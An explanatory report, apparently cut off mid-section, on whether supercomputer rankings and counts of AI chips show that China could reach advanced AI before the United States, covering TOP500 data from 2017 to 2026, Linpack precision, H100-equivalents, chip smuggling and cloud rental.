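# Where the world's most powerful computers are, and whether a rival state could reach advanced AI first

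## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In November 2017 China overtook the United States in the number of machines on the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. *China Pulls Ahead of U.S. in Latest TOP500 List* (Feldman, 2017) counted 202 Chinese machines and 143 American ones. A supercomputer is a very large number of processors working together on one problem, such as a weather forecast or the simulation of an exploding warhead. Artificial intelligence also needs enormous amounts of calculation, so it was easy to infer that the country with the most powerful computers would build the most powerful AI, and that this country would now be China. There were similar headlines in June 2026, when a Chinese machine called LineShine took first place. The Associated Press (2026) described the list as "sometimes viewed as a measure of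 a nation's technological prowess".

Few people spelled the inference out. It worked mostly by placement. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2017), in *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology*, told Congress that China was "now on par with the United States in artificial intelligence" and, two items further down, that China had the world's two fastest supercomputers. It never said that one explained the other. Qian (2017), in *China Beats US in AI Data and Application*, wrote for the Chinese business service Yicai Global under a headline that had China overtaking in computing power as well, then conceded in the text that the United States still firmly controlled the core chip technology. A later scorecard did turn the idea into arithmetic. Castro and McLaughlin (2021), in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, shared out 100 points for national strength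 in AI, two of them for the number of machines on the TOP500 and two for their combined speed. (The United States came out ahead anyway, by 44.6 points to 32.0.)

Some of the doubters were Chinese. Wang, in *China's supercomputer dominates world Top 500 again*, quoted Liu Jun of Inspur, a Chinese company that had built dozens of the listed machines. Liu thought the count meant little while American companies controlled the processors inside. The Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi went further and named supercomputers and theory as China's biggest shortcomings in AI. The World Economic Forum's *China or America* (2017) reported his remark in the same month as the headline. An Axios opinion piece from that year, *China will win the AI race* (2017), based its prediction on research talent, data, light regulation and public enthusiasm, not on supercomputers.

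### Four steps from a machine to a lead

Written out, the inference runs as follows.

1. A powerful machine stands in a country.
2. That country's AI developers can use it.
3. Its use yields more capable AI.
4. That capability arrives sooner than the rival's.

The TOP500 is relevant mainly to the first of these. It covers only machines whose owners choose to enter them, and most of the big American cloud companies do not enter theirs, as Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) pointed out.

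A country's total can also include machines that are of no use to its AI developers. The American total includes El Capitan, the fastest American system on the list, which belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to Reuters, the US government uses it to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons. A country's total can also miss machines that its developers use, because they can rent them abroad. Access mattered less to the argument when governments and universities owned most large computers of every kind. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 machines built for AI between 2019 and 2025 and found that companies' share of the total performance had grown rapidly, while the share held by governments and academia had shrunk.

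Whether using a powerful computer leads to advanced AI capability depends on the kind of machine, the software, and the people running it. Many of the terms below help explain how use leads to capability.

Timing also matters, because a state can have plenty of compute (computing power, whether as a stock of machines or as the number of operations a task uses) and still come second if the other state has more or uses it better. The follower can cheaply close part of the gap through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a more capable one. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, would expect a bigger gap between American and Chinese models without distillation. Because distillation needs a better model to copy from, it can shorten a lag, but it is much harder to see how it could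 put the follower in front.

If a step in the argument fails, the headline no longer supports the conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, because China might reach advanced AI first for reasons unconnected with any supercomputer.

### Operations, precision and AI chips

Engineers rate a computer by the number of operations it performs each second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. The usual unit is the flop, short for floating-point operation. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. An exaflop is a thousand times more, or a one followed by eighteen zeros (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). The fastest machine of 2017 ran at 93 petaflops. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine runs at 2.198 exaflops, about 24 times as fast.

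These figures come from Linpack, the benchmark behind the TOP500, which measures how long a computer takes to solve a large system of linear equations. Linpack requires high-precision arithmetic, in which the computer stores each number in 64 bits, enough for about sixteen decimal digits. Weather simulations need that precision because each step builds on the last and small errors accumulate. AI models need far less, and developers routinely use numbers of 16 or 8 bits, though an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Circuits for low-precision numbers are small, so a designer can fit many more of them onto a chip.

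Which of two machines ranks higher can therefore depend on the precision of the arithmetic. On Linpack, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine beat El Capitan by 2.198 exaflops to 1.809. On a companion test that allows lower precision for part of the work, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops and LineShine came fourth with 7.92. LineShine runs only on general-purpose processors and lacks the circuits El Capitan has for low-precision work.

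An AI chip is a processor designed around this low-precision arithmetic. The most common type descends from the graphics processing unit (GPU). In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) calls the GPU's role in AI an unexpected historical convergence, because engineers had built GPUs to draw images by splitting the work among many small cores, and neural networks turned out to need their work split the same way. Nvidia sells the most AI chips. Google designs its own (TPUs), Amazon has Trainium, and China's leading design is Huawei's Ascend.

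These chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them would be misleading. The research group Epoch AI therefore converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a chip that Nvidia first shipped in late 2022. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) defines a chip's value in this unit as its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no public 8-bit rating, so You and colleagues assume twice its 16-bit rating, or between 1,500 and 1,600 trillion operations per second. The H100's figure is about 1,979 trillion, so each 910C counts as 0.76 to 0.81 H100-equivalents, and 100,000 of them count as 76,000 to 81,000.

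The H100-equivalent measures peak speed, which no chip sustains in real work, and it ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes against the H100's 80, yet it still counts as roughly one H100-equivalent. The unit also can't be converted into Linpack scores. On paper, some 1,100 H100s perform as many operations per second as LineShine did in taking first place, but the H100 figure counts 8-bit operations and LineShine's counts 64-bit ones, so the two aren't comparable.

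### Why more compute has meant more capable models

A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training. During training, the computer shows the model a piece of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce the error, and repeats. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. A single answer takes very little computing by comparison, but a company may have to supply billions of them, so training and inference compete for the same machines.

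A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A machine sustaining one exaflop of low-precision arithmetic would finish in about ten weeks.

Developers train larger models on more text because a larger model can store more patterns and more text gives it more to learn them from. Errors have fallen fairly steadily as developers increased both size and training text. The basic methods are old. Hwang traces neural networks to the 1950s and argues that a shortage of computing power held them back for decades. The turning point came in 2012, at an annual image-recognition contest. No entry in the two previous years had an error rate below 25 percent, but a neural network called AlexNet achieved this at its first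 attempt. Since then, more compute has also helped less directly, by letting researchers run more experiments and finished models work longer on hard problems.

This is an observed regularity, and better algorithms can get the same result from fewer operations. Analysts therefore speak of effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, named four drivers (hardware, data, research and the commercial sector) and scored each country on all of them. He put China's overall capability at about half of America's, with China ahead only in data. Still, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group, told Ostrovsky that compute is arguably the biggest single driver of progress. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, made a similar point in 2024, saying that his company had never lacked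 money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### Three meanings of "first"

Heim told Ostrovsky that people have many different ideas of what the two countries are racing towards. Three of these ideas should be kept separate, because evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most modest milestone is parity with the best public model. A country reaches it when one of its developers releases a model as capable as any the public can use. A country can gain or lose parity with each release. The natural measure of parity is the lag, which is the time one country's developers take to reach a level of capability after the other's have reached it.

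Automating AI research means that a developer's AI systems take over the work of its own researchers, from proposing experiments to writing the code and judging the results. If better AI then speeds up AI development, a lead of a few months might grow instead of closing. The automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so both need compute. A company that had automated its research would also have good reason to keep its best system for its own use, in which case comparing public models would not reveal the automation.

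The most ambitious meaning of reaching advanced AI first is gaining a lasting advantage over other states. Axios' *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet* (2018) reported that leading strategists believed whoever first invents a superintelligent machine "will gain undisputed leverage over everyone else". Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a related idea in Washington in 2026, that America could "lock in" its advantage for good, and, as its title suggests, considers this hubris. An early lead becomes a lasting advantage only if the other state cannot catch up by building, copying or stealing the technology before the leader has turned its lead into power. That requires a separate argument, which many people who talk of a race leave out.

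Reaching advanced AI first may also not be what matters most. Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that a state's ability to spread a technology through its economy deserves more attention than its ability to invent it, and he finds that China is weak at spreading technology. His earlier study warned that China might define winning differently from the United States, and it treated economic benefit as China's main motive.

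As of December 2026, the United States leads China, so the two are not at parity. The strongest publicly available models are American. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind; Ostrovsky reported an average lag of seven months at the start of the year. American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so outsiders cannot measure the full gap. The hardware gap is wide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

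### What each kind of evidence can contribute

CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* says "there is no one formula" for deciding who is winning, and Heim complained to Ostrovsky that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have". The available evidence bears on different steps of the inference. Supercomputer rankings give speeds that owners measured under common rules, but they cover a shrinking and unrepresentative part of the world's machines. Counts of AI chips and data centres cover the right kind of hardware, but companies rarely publish their numbers, so analysts estimate them from revenue, prices and satellite images. Production and trade records help analysts estimate how many chips go unannounced, including smuggled ones, and how many more a country could make next year.

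Tests of models measure capability directly rather than inferring it from hardware. They are the best evidence on parity, but they show little about anything a laboratory keeps private. There are only forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and these inherit any errors in the chip counts and test scores they use.

The four steps also assume that two states are racing. Official documents can confirm or contradict that assumption, and past races, such as the one for the atomic bomb, give some idea of how often governments have misjudged their rivals. Researchers use game theory and simulated crises to explore how a state might act if it believed it was ahead or behind. The check on all such reasoning is what governments and companies have actually done, as shown by their laws, safety commitments and agreements. Any reading of that record has to allow for the fact that a government acts on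 the gap it believes exists, which may differ from the real one.

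## Supercomputer rankings: the 2017 list and what it missed

### How a machine gets onto the list

To enter a computer in the TOP500, its owner or manufacturer runs the Linpack benchmark and submits the score with a description of the machine. A small group of computer scientists in the United States and Germany ranks the entries but does not survey the world's computers. Under the rules in the call for entries (TOP500, 2026), the compilers cross-check entries, contact a random sample of sites, and may remove any machine whose main purpose is to score well.

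Some machines on the list never ran the benchmark, Linpack. Addison Snell, who heads the market research firm Intersect360 Research, told a congressional commission eight months before the 2017 headline that a manufacturer can run Linpack on one machine and use that result to enter others with the same configuration (Snell, 2017, *China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech*). The manufacturer sometimes names the customer only as "Government" or "Automotive". Running the benchmark takes time and expertise, so those who do it usually want recognition or, if they sell computers, advertising.

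The benchmark times how long a computer takes to solve a large set of linear equations with random coefficients. The computer uses elimination, much as a schoolchild solves two equations by hand. Solving n equations with n unknowns takes about ⅔n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the time. Ten million equations need about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A computer that solves them in five minutes scores 2.2 exaflops, which is roughly LineShine's speed. Sunway TaihuLight, the Chinese machine that led the list in 2017, would have needed two hours. Entrants may choose n, and TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises them to pick the largest problem that fits in the machine's memory.

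Entrants may not choose the precision. The rules forbid solving the equations roughly with low-precision numbers and then refining the answer, although this can reach the same accuracy in much less time. This keeps scores comparable from one decade to the next, but it also means that low-precision circuits add nothing to a machine's rank.

Linpack scores overstate a machine's performance even on most scientific work. A second benchmark, HPCG, uses equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. In Asian Scientist's *The View From The TOP500*, Jack Dongarra, one of the list's compilers, calls the two tests "bookends" and expects most real applications to fall between them, nearer the HPCG score. In November 2017 TaihuLight scored 93 petaflops on Linpack but less than half a petaflop on HPCG, where it came fifth. Japan's K computer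 came first on HPCG and tenth on the main list. On TOP500's *About* page, the compilers complain that politicians treat a machine's rank as if it held for every application.

### The count of November 2017

China had 202 machines on the list and the United States had 143, followed by Japan with 35, Germany with about 20 (TOP500's two accounts differ by one), France with 18 and the United Kingdom with 15. Six months earlier, the United States had led China by 169 to 160. Feldman reported that China had also moved ahead in combined speed, with 35.4 percent of the list's total compared with 29.6 percent for the United States.

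The distribution behind those percentages is very uneven. All 500 machines together reached 845 petaflops, and multiplying that total by the two countries' shares gives their speeds, which can then be broken down.

| November 2017 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 202 | 143 |
| Combined speed (petaflops) | 299 | 250 |
| Two fastest machines | 127 | 35 |
| All the others | 172 | 215 |
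| Average of the others | 0.86 | 1.53 |

China led the United States by 49 petaflops, but TaihuLight alone supplied 93, so the United States would have been ahead without it. China's second large machine, Tianhe-2, ran at 33.9 petaflops. China's other 200 machines totaled 172 petaflops, and their average speed was not far above the 0.55 petaflops needed to make the list.

The number of small machines on the list depended heavily on who submitted entries. Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer that sold mainly in its home market, had 20 machines on the list in June 2017 and 56 in November, a rise of 36. China's total rose by 42 in the same period. If most of the new Inspur machines were in China, Inspur accounts for most of the increase that made the headline. The machines were presumably real, but a company that submits its customers' computers in bulk can greatly change a country's total in six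 months even if little has been built in that time.

TOP500's *Highlights* (2017) counted 471 machines with Intel processors. Only 29 machines on the list lacked them, so at least 173 of China's 202 must have run on American processors, including Tianhe-2. TaihuLight was an exception and used processors that Chinese engineers had designed.

Dependence on American suppliers was even greater for accelerators, the extra chips that speed up the kind of calculations AI needs. Only 102 machines had any, and 86 of those used Nvidia's. The other 398 machines, about four-fifths of the list, had none, so the list is a poor guide to AI hardware even for 2017.

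The US had already used this dependence against China. From February 2015 the Commerce Department required licences for supercomputer parts sent to China's National University of Defense Technology and three national centres, saying the university had used American parts to simulate nuclear explosions. The USCC, the commission to which Snell testified, noted that the rule had stopped an upgrade of Tianhe-2 and expected difficulties for at least 154 other Chinese machines with Intel components. China therefore did not have a secure lead in hardware, however many supercomputers it had on the list.

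### How people read the list

Snell had warned against relying on the number of machines on the list before China took the lead by that measure. After China's count jumped in 2016, he told the commission that the country had "suddenly discovered the TOP500 list", not supercomputing itself. Measured by revenue, the United States used five times as much supercomputing as China, because American industry used it far more widely. But Snell also thought the United States was falling behind at the leading edge and that China's investment in its own processor designs should not be discounted.

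The USCC listed the ranking among its key findings but put his caveat about the count in a footnote. It also reported a forecast for the next milestone, an exascale computer, which is one that reaches a full exaflop. Meng Xiangfei of the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin expected a Chinese prototype in 2018 and a working machine by 2020, provided that the necessary processors could be developed. The US Department of Energy had brought its own target forward from 2023 to 2021, still a year later than Meng's date for a working machine.

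Ding, the researcher who scored China's overall AI capability at about half of America's, used the list most carefully. His *Deciphering China's AI Dream* appeared four months after the headline but relied on the June 2017 edition, in which the United States still had a narrow lead. He was interested in the trend from 2014, when China had 76 machines and the United States had 232, to 2017, when the two countries were almost level. He thought this demonstrated China's "potential to catch-up to world leaders in AI hardware".

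That is a limited claim about industrial ability. Ding left supercomputers out when he scored the two countries' hardware, because he considered much of their link to AI speculative. He noted that Chinese supercomputers with Chinese chips had so far served only scientific projects, and that nobody could buy those chips on the open market. He also cited a warning from the physicist Larry Smarr that excellence in traditional supercomputers might matter less if other countries built machines specifically for AI.

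On the measures Ding chose instead, China was far behind the United States. China made 4 percent of the world's semiconductors in 2015, and the United States made 50 percent. Four of the ten leading American chip companies specialised in GPUs, and none of the ten leading Chinese ones did. Chinese factories met less than 13 percent of the country's demand for integrated circuits. Ding concluded that catching up in AI hardware "may take a long time, if it happens at all".

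The most thorough assessment of the period cited the TOP500 as an encouraging sign but did not count it. This seems right. A country that can build TaihuLight has engineers who can design processors and connect tens of thousands of them, and those skills carry over to AI, but they don't supply the chips.

### From 202 machines to 18

In late 2025 the list contained four exascale machines, three of them American. The fourth was Germany's JUPITER, which TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) described as the first outside the United States. Five years after the date Meng forecast for a Chinese exascale machine, none had appeared on the list. Either the forecast was wrong or China had a machine and chose not to enter it, and the list is equally consistent with both.

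China had by then stopped taking part. Reuters dates the end of Chinese submissions to 2023 and links it to years of American export controls. An entry identifies a machine's site, processors and manufacturer, which could help officials decide what to restrict next, and the 2015 controls had already applied to centres with machines on the list. Chinese owners had entered the TOP500 for prestige, but may eventually have decided that it was not worth this risk.

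By November 2026 China had 18 machines on the list, which put it seventh, while the United States had 163. China's count was down nine-tenths from 2017, but the country had not lost nine-tenths of its supercomputers. Machines drop off the list as faster ones arrive, and the speed needed to stay on it rose from 0.55 petaflops in 2017 to 2.86 in 2026. China's ordinary machines of 2017, which averaged 0.86 petaflops, would have fallen below that line even if all of them were still running. China had few new entries to replace them, so its count was bound to fall sharply.

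LineShine is the main exception. It took first place in June 2026 without having appeared on any earlier list, and Xinhua reported in November that it had kept the position. It is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 13,789,440 cores, with 304 per processor, which works out at 45,360 processors. The processors, the network connecting them and the operating system are all Chinese. Unlike TaihuLight in 2017, LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, so its first place isn't merely a product of the Linpack test. But it uses a lot of power for its speed, drawing 42 megawatts against El Capitan's 30.

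LineShine's weakness is low-precision work, as its fourth place on the mixed-precision test indicated. That test lets a machine find a rough solution and refine it later, which Linpack forbids. LineShine ran 3.6 times faster on it than on Linpack, while El Capitan ran more than nine times faster. CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank and uses Nvidia's B200 chips, ranked only 21st on the main list. LineShine was 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on Linpack but only 2.4 times as fast on the mixed-precision test.

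Experts who spoke to Reuters doubted that LineShine indicated much about AI. It contains no advanced AI chips, probably because export controls still cover the tools for making them. Snell, nine years after his testimony, was surprised that China had submitted the machine, but not that it was the fastest on the list. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, whom Ding had thanked in 2018 for his point about the limited use of China's supercomputers, suspected that China was trying to persuade the world that export controls were useless.

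That may well be the motive, but it does not diminish the achievement. In 2017 most of China's listed machines could not have been built without Intel. LineShine shows that Chinese engineers can now reach the top of the list with a processor of their own design, despite the controls. Ding saw this potential in the earlier rankings. His reservation about them also applies here, because the entry form has no line for which factory made the processors or how many more it could produce.

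### The machines that are missing

Well before 2017, American companies were building very large computers that did not appear on the list. Snell described a separate "hyperscale" market, the data centres behind search engines, social networks and cloud services, and said that it had become the centre of AI development. His examples were seven American companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and the Chinese companies Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. Spending on these data centres, which the TOP500 mostly misses, came to 35 billion dollars in 2016, against 30 billion for the whole supercomputing market. Snell cautioned that most hyperscale data centres suited large numbers of small jobs and would be a poor fit for scientific simulations.

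AI training changed that, because it needs thousands of chips working on a single job. By 2025 the largest private clusters rivalled anything on the list. El Capitan was then officially the world's fastest computer, but Reuters reports that Pilz and colleagues, in their study of 500 AI supercomputers, found that Colossus, built by xAI (now owned by SpaceX), was probably already more powerful. The comparison is an estimate because TOP500 has no score for Colossus, and a machine can be better for AI without being better at Linpack. Still, the list didn't show that a company had built a machine comparable to El Capitan or more powerful.

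Goodrich made a bolder claim about the 2026 list, that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered their systems. Nobody outside those companies can check this. One of them, Microsoft, did enter a machine called Eagle, which uses Nvidia's H100 chips and ranked seventh in June 2026 with 561 petaflops. That single entry doesn't show how many other clusters Microsoft has or how large they are.

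The list misses Chinese machines too. In April 2026 China's industry ministry reported that the country had 1,882 exaflops of computing power for AI. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared this with China's total on the TOP500 and warned that the two figures were not directly comparable. Presumably the ministry counted low-precision operations, which would inflate its figure relative to a Linpack total. If 1,882 exaflops was more than 6,000 times the listed total, China's listed machines had at most 0.31 exaflops. Two months later LineShine's submission added 2.2 exaflops. If the ministry's figure stayed the same, that one submission would have cut the ratio from 6,000 to about 750.

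These omissions undermine the 2017 headline more than any flaw in Linpack does. Owners can choose not to submit their machines, so a country's total on the list is a minimum. China had at least 299 petaflops and the United States at least 250, but those figures don't settle which had more. Comparing them requires some reason to think that both countries left out about the same amount, and the evidence from 2017 suggested that they didn't. American industry used far more supercomputing than its listed machines implied, and most of the big hyperscale companies were American.

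### What a rank can show about AI

A high rank is good evidence that a machine exists and works. TOP500's compilers have seen many new systems that were too unstable to finish the benchmark, so completing it across 45,360 processors is a feat of engineering. Ding conceded that supercomputers might matter more to AI if researchers learned to use large numbers of connected processors in one place. Developers have since done this, though with AI chips. Skill in building such machines is therefore more relevant to AI now than in 2017. The typical listed machine is also closer to an AI cluster now. In 2017, 102 of the 500 machines had accelerators. By November 2026, 291 did, according to *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a report in the Russian trade publication ServerNews.

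A low rank on the list, or absence from it, is evidence of very little. Changes between editions don't reliably show that a country is gaining or losing ground either, because a change in its policy on submissions looks the same as a change in computing power. Between 2017 and 2026, the number of US machines on the list rose from 143 to 163, while the number of Chinese machines fell from 202 to 18. Over the same period, China went from first place to having no machines in the top ten, then back to first. No single account of Chinese AI explains all of these changes, most of which result from who submitted entries.

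A new system from the state telecommunications company China Telecom ranks far below China's LineShine on the November 2026 list, but it may be more relevant to AI. The system, which ServerNews singled out, combines processors from Hygon with accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese chip designers. It is part of a commercial cloud service, so AI developers could in principle rent it.

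## Counts of AI chips and data centres by country

American rules keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China, but ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, gained access to them by renting computing power from a company in Malaysia, according to Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026). Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* identifies the company as Aolani Cloud and reports that the hardware consists of about 36,000 B200 chips, costing more than 2.5 billion dollars.

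Those 36,000 chips count towards Malaysia's total if chips are classified by location or owner, but towards China's if they are classified by user. If an American cloud company had owned them, the three methods would have assigned them to three different countries.

The location of chips matters most in a crisis, because a government can seize or switch off any in its territory. Their owners decide who can rent them and at what price. But only the compute that a country's developers use improves its models, and this is the hardest to count because cloud companies rarely publish what each customer rents.

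### Where the chips stand

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues base their shares by country on 470 individual machines. Each one contained AI chips, stood on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI machine. To find them, the team searched the web for company announcements, picked out TOP500 entries with many GPUs, and used a list of well-known AI models to find the machines behind them. They then looked up each machine's chips, owner and opening date by hand.

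In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance in this dataset and China about 15 percent, which makes the American lead 5 to 1. In H100-equivalents the same machines come to 850,000 and 110,000, or 7.7 to 1. (The text of the study says "almost 9 times", which doesn't fit its own figures.)

The two ratios differ because the percentages are based on 16-bit operations and the H100-equivalents on 8-bit ones. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip that is no faster at 8 bits equals half as many H100s on the 8-bit measure. Much of the Chinese total evidently comes from such chips. Whether the lead was fivefold or nearly eightfold depends on how much work developers do in 8-bit arithmetic, and Pilz and colleagues say training has only partly moved to it.

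The dataset's bigger weakness is that it contains between 10 and 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is also uneven, with about half of Meta's machines included and none of Apple's. With so many machines missing, one entry can noticeably change a country's total. Colossus, with its 200,000 chips, supplies almost a quarter of the American figure and is nearly twice as large as all the Chinese machines together. China's share rose from about 20 percent in 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 percent, and Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether that peak was real. They were also unsure whether the processors in Sunway OceanLight, a very large Chinese machine, counted as AI chips, but they included it.

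If Chinese owners hide more than American ones do, the true gap is smaller than it appears in the dataset. Pilz and colleagues think the national shares are probably sound because they could check them against other data. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's cluster data, was more cautious. It told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, citing "the broader opacity surrounding China's computing infrastructure data".

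Trade records provide a check that does not rely on public announcements of machines. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI combined customs records from around the world with figures for domestic production to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. Roughly, they added each country's imports to its production and subtracted its exports. They put the United States' share at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Dan Wang also gives "roughly seven times" in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, without giving a source.

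Estimating computing power from customs records has its own problems. Customs forms record the value of a shipment, not the speed of the chips inside, so researchers have to convert dollars into compute. Smugglers misreport what they ship. A server may also clear customs months before anyone switches it on.

Still, the two methods agree more closely than they first appear to. The American, Chinese and European machines in the cluster dataset add up to just over a million H100-equivalents, so China's share in that unit cannot be more than 11 percent, close to the trade-based figure. Both methods also put the United States at roughly three-quarters of the total. The cluster dataset would miss a secret cluster, and the trade-based estimate would miss a false customs declaration, so both could be wrong in the same direction, but that is less likely than either one being wrong.

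### Who owns them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips each owner has, starting from sales data. Nvidia, AMD and other suppliers report revenue, from which analysts can estimate how many chips they delivered. Epoch AI then divides these chips among buyers, using company disclosures, press reports and public market research. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and publishes the median.

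Epoch AI reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The American total is higher because it also includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

China's total is harder to estimate. Epoch AI identifies most Chinese purchases by the type of chip, since the models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export rules went almost entirely to Chinese buyers, as did Huawei's chips. This count excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including them would bring China's total to about 2 million, of which smuggled chips make up about a third.

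The world total is about 20 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* takes that figure from Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Including Huawei's output would raise it slightly. Chinese companies therefore owned roughly 6 percent of the world's AI compute without the smuggled chips and 10 percent with them. The five American companies owned about 11 times as much as Chinese companies without the smuggled chips, or about 7 times as much with them. Most of the disagreement between estimates of the Chinese stock comes from uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips.

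Figures for the end of 2025 are also going out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth held steady at that rate, each year's chips would provide one and a half times as much compute as all the chips sold before them. A country that missed one year's deliveries would lose more than half its share of the world's compute, even if all its existing chips kept running.

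Chip ownership is an imperfect measure of who is developing AI. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent chips to thousands of customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important American developers, barely appear in a count of owners because they don't own most of the compute they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

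### Who uses them

Epoch AI began a separate dataset in 2026 to fill this gap. It estimates how much compute the leading developers use for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

The gap between individual developers is much smaller than the gap between countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1 nationally but only about 3.5 to 1 between one leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. The gap is smaller between laboratories because the chips in the United States are split among several leading laboratories and everyone else who owns or rents them.

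| What is compared | Date | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, 16-bit speed | March 2025 | 5 to 1 |
| The same machines in H100-equivalents | March 2025 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Compute delivered since 2022 | October 2026 | 7 to 1 |
| Compute of five American owners and all Chinese ones, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | 11 to 1 |
| Parrack's national estimate | October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
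| One leading developer on each side | October 2026 | 3.5 to 1 |

The relevant ratio depends on what the compute is used for. A single developer trains a frontier model, so the last line is the most relevant to who trains a better one next year. The ratio in that line overstates the advantage in research speed, because researchers can't divide their work perfectly among more machines. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. For running finished models, the national ratio applies almost in full, because twice as many chips can serve about twice as many users. Parrack concludes that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China if the two countries' models were equally good.

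He also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. On his ratios, pooling would put China ahead only if its leading developer now has less than about 29 percent of the country's compute. If that developer has 20 percent, its American counterpart, with 3.5 times as much, has the equivalent of 70 percent of China's compute, and a China that pooled everything would overtake it. If the Chinese developer has 40 percent, the American one has the equivalent of 140 percent, and pooling would not be enough. The concentration of Chinese compute therefore matters as much here as its total, and outsiders know even less about it.

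China has been trying to pool compute since 2022. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a National Unified Computing Power Network, meant to share capacity across the country much as an electrical grid shares power. Such a network is better suited to answering users' questions than to training one large model, which requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. However, Pilz and colleagues expect developers to spread training runs over several sites more often, because there may be no single site with enough electricity.

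China could narrow the national gap by renting compute abroad, without any pooling. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling covers only chips that physically entered China. It excludes cloud compute that Chinese customers use elsewhere, which Epoch AI notes was generally permitted under American export rules at the time. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold and subtracts those that went to China or to companies with no cloud business, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the compute set aside for American frontier laboratories leaves about 9 million available to rent on the commercial market.

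That figure is the most that Chinese developers could rent, and it doesn't show how much they do rent. But a tenth of it would be 900,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of China's own stock at the end of 2025. Counts by location and owner would assign none of this to China. ByteDance's chips in Malaysia alone are equivalent to more than 80,000 H100s, because they are B200s, which each perform over twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Huawei has spent three years building a campus with the same capacity in Inner Mongolia.

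### Horinger and Colossus 2

The campus is at Horinger, near the city of Hohhot. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its chips, all Huawei Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, have the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, and that its computers draw up to 170 megawatts.

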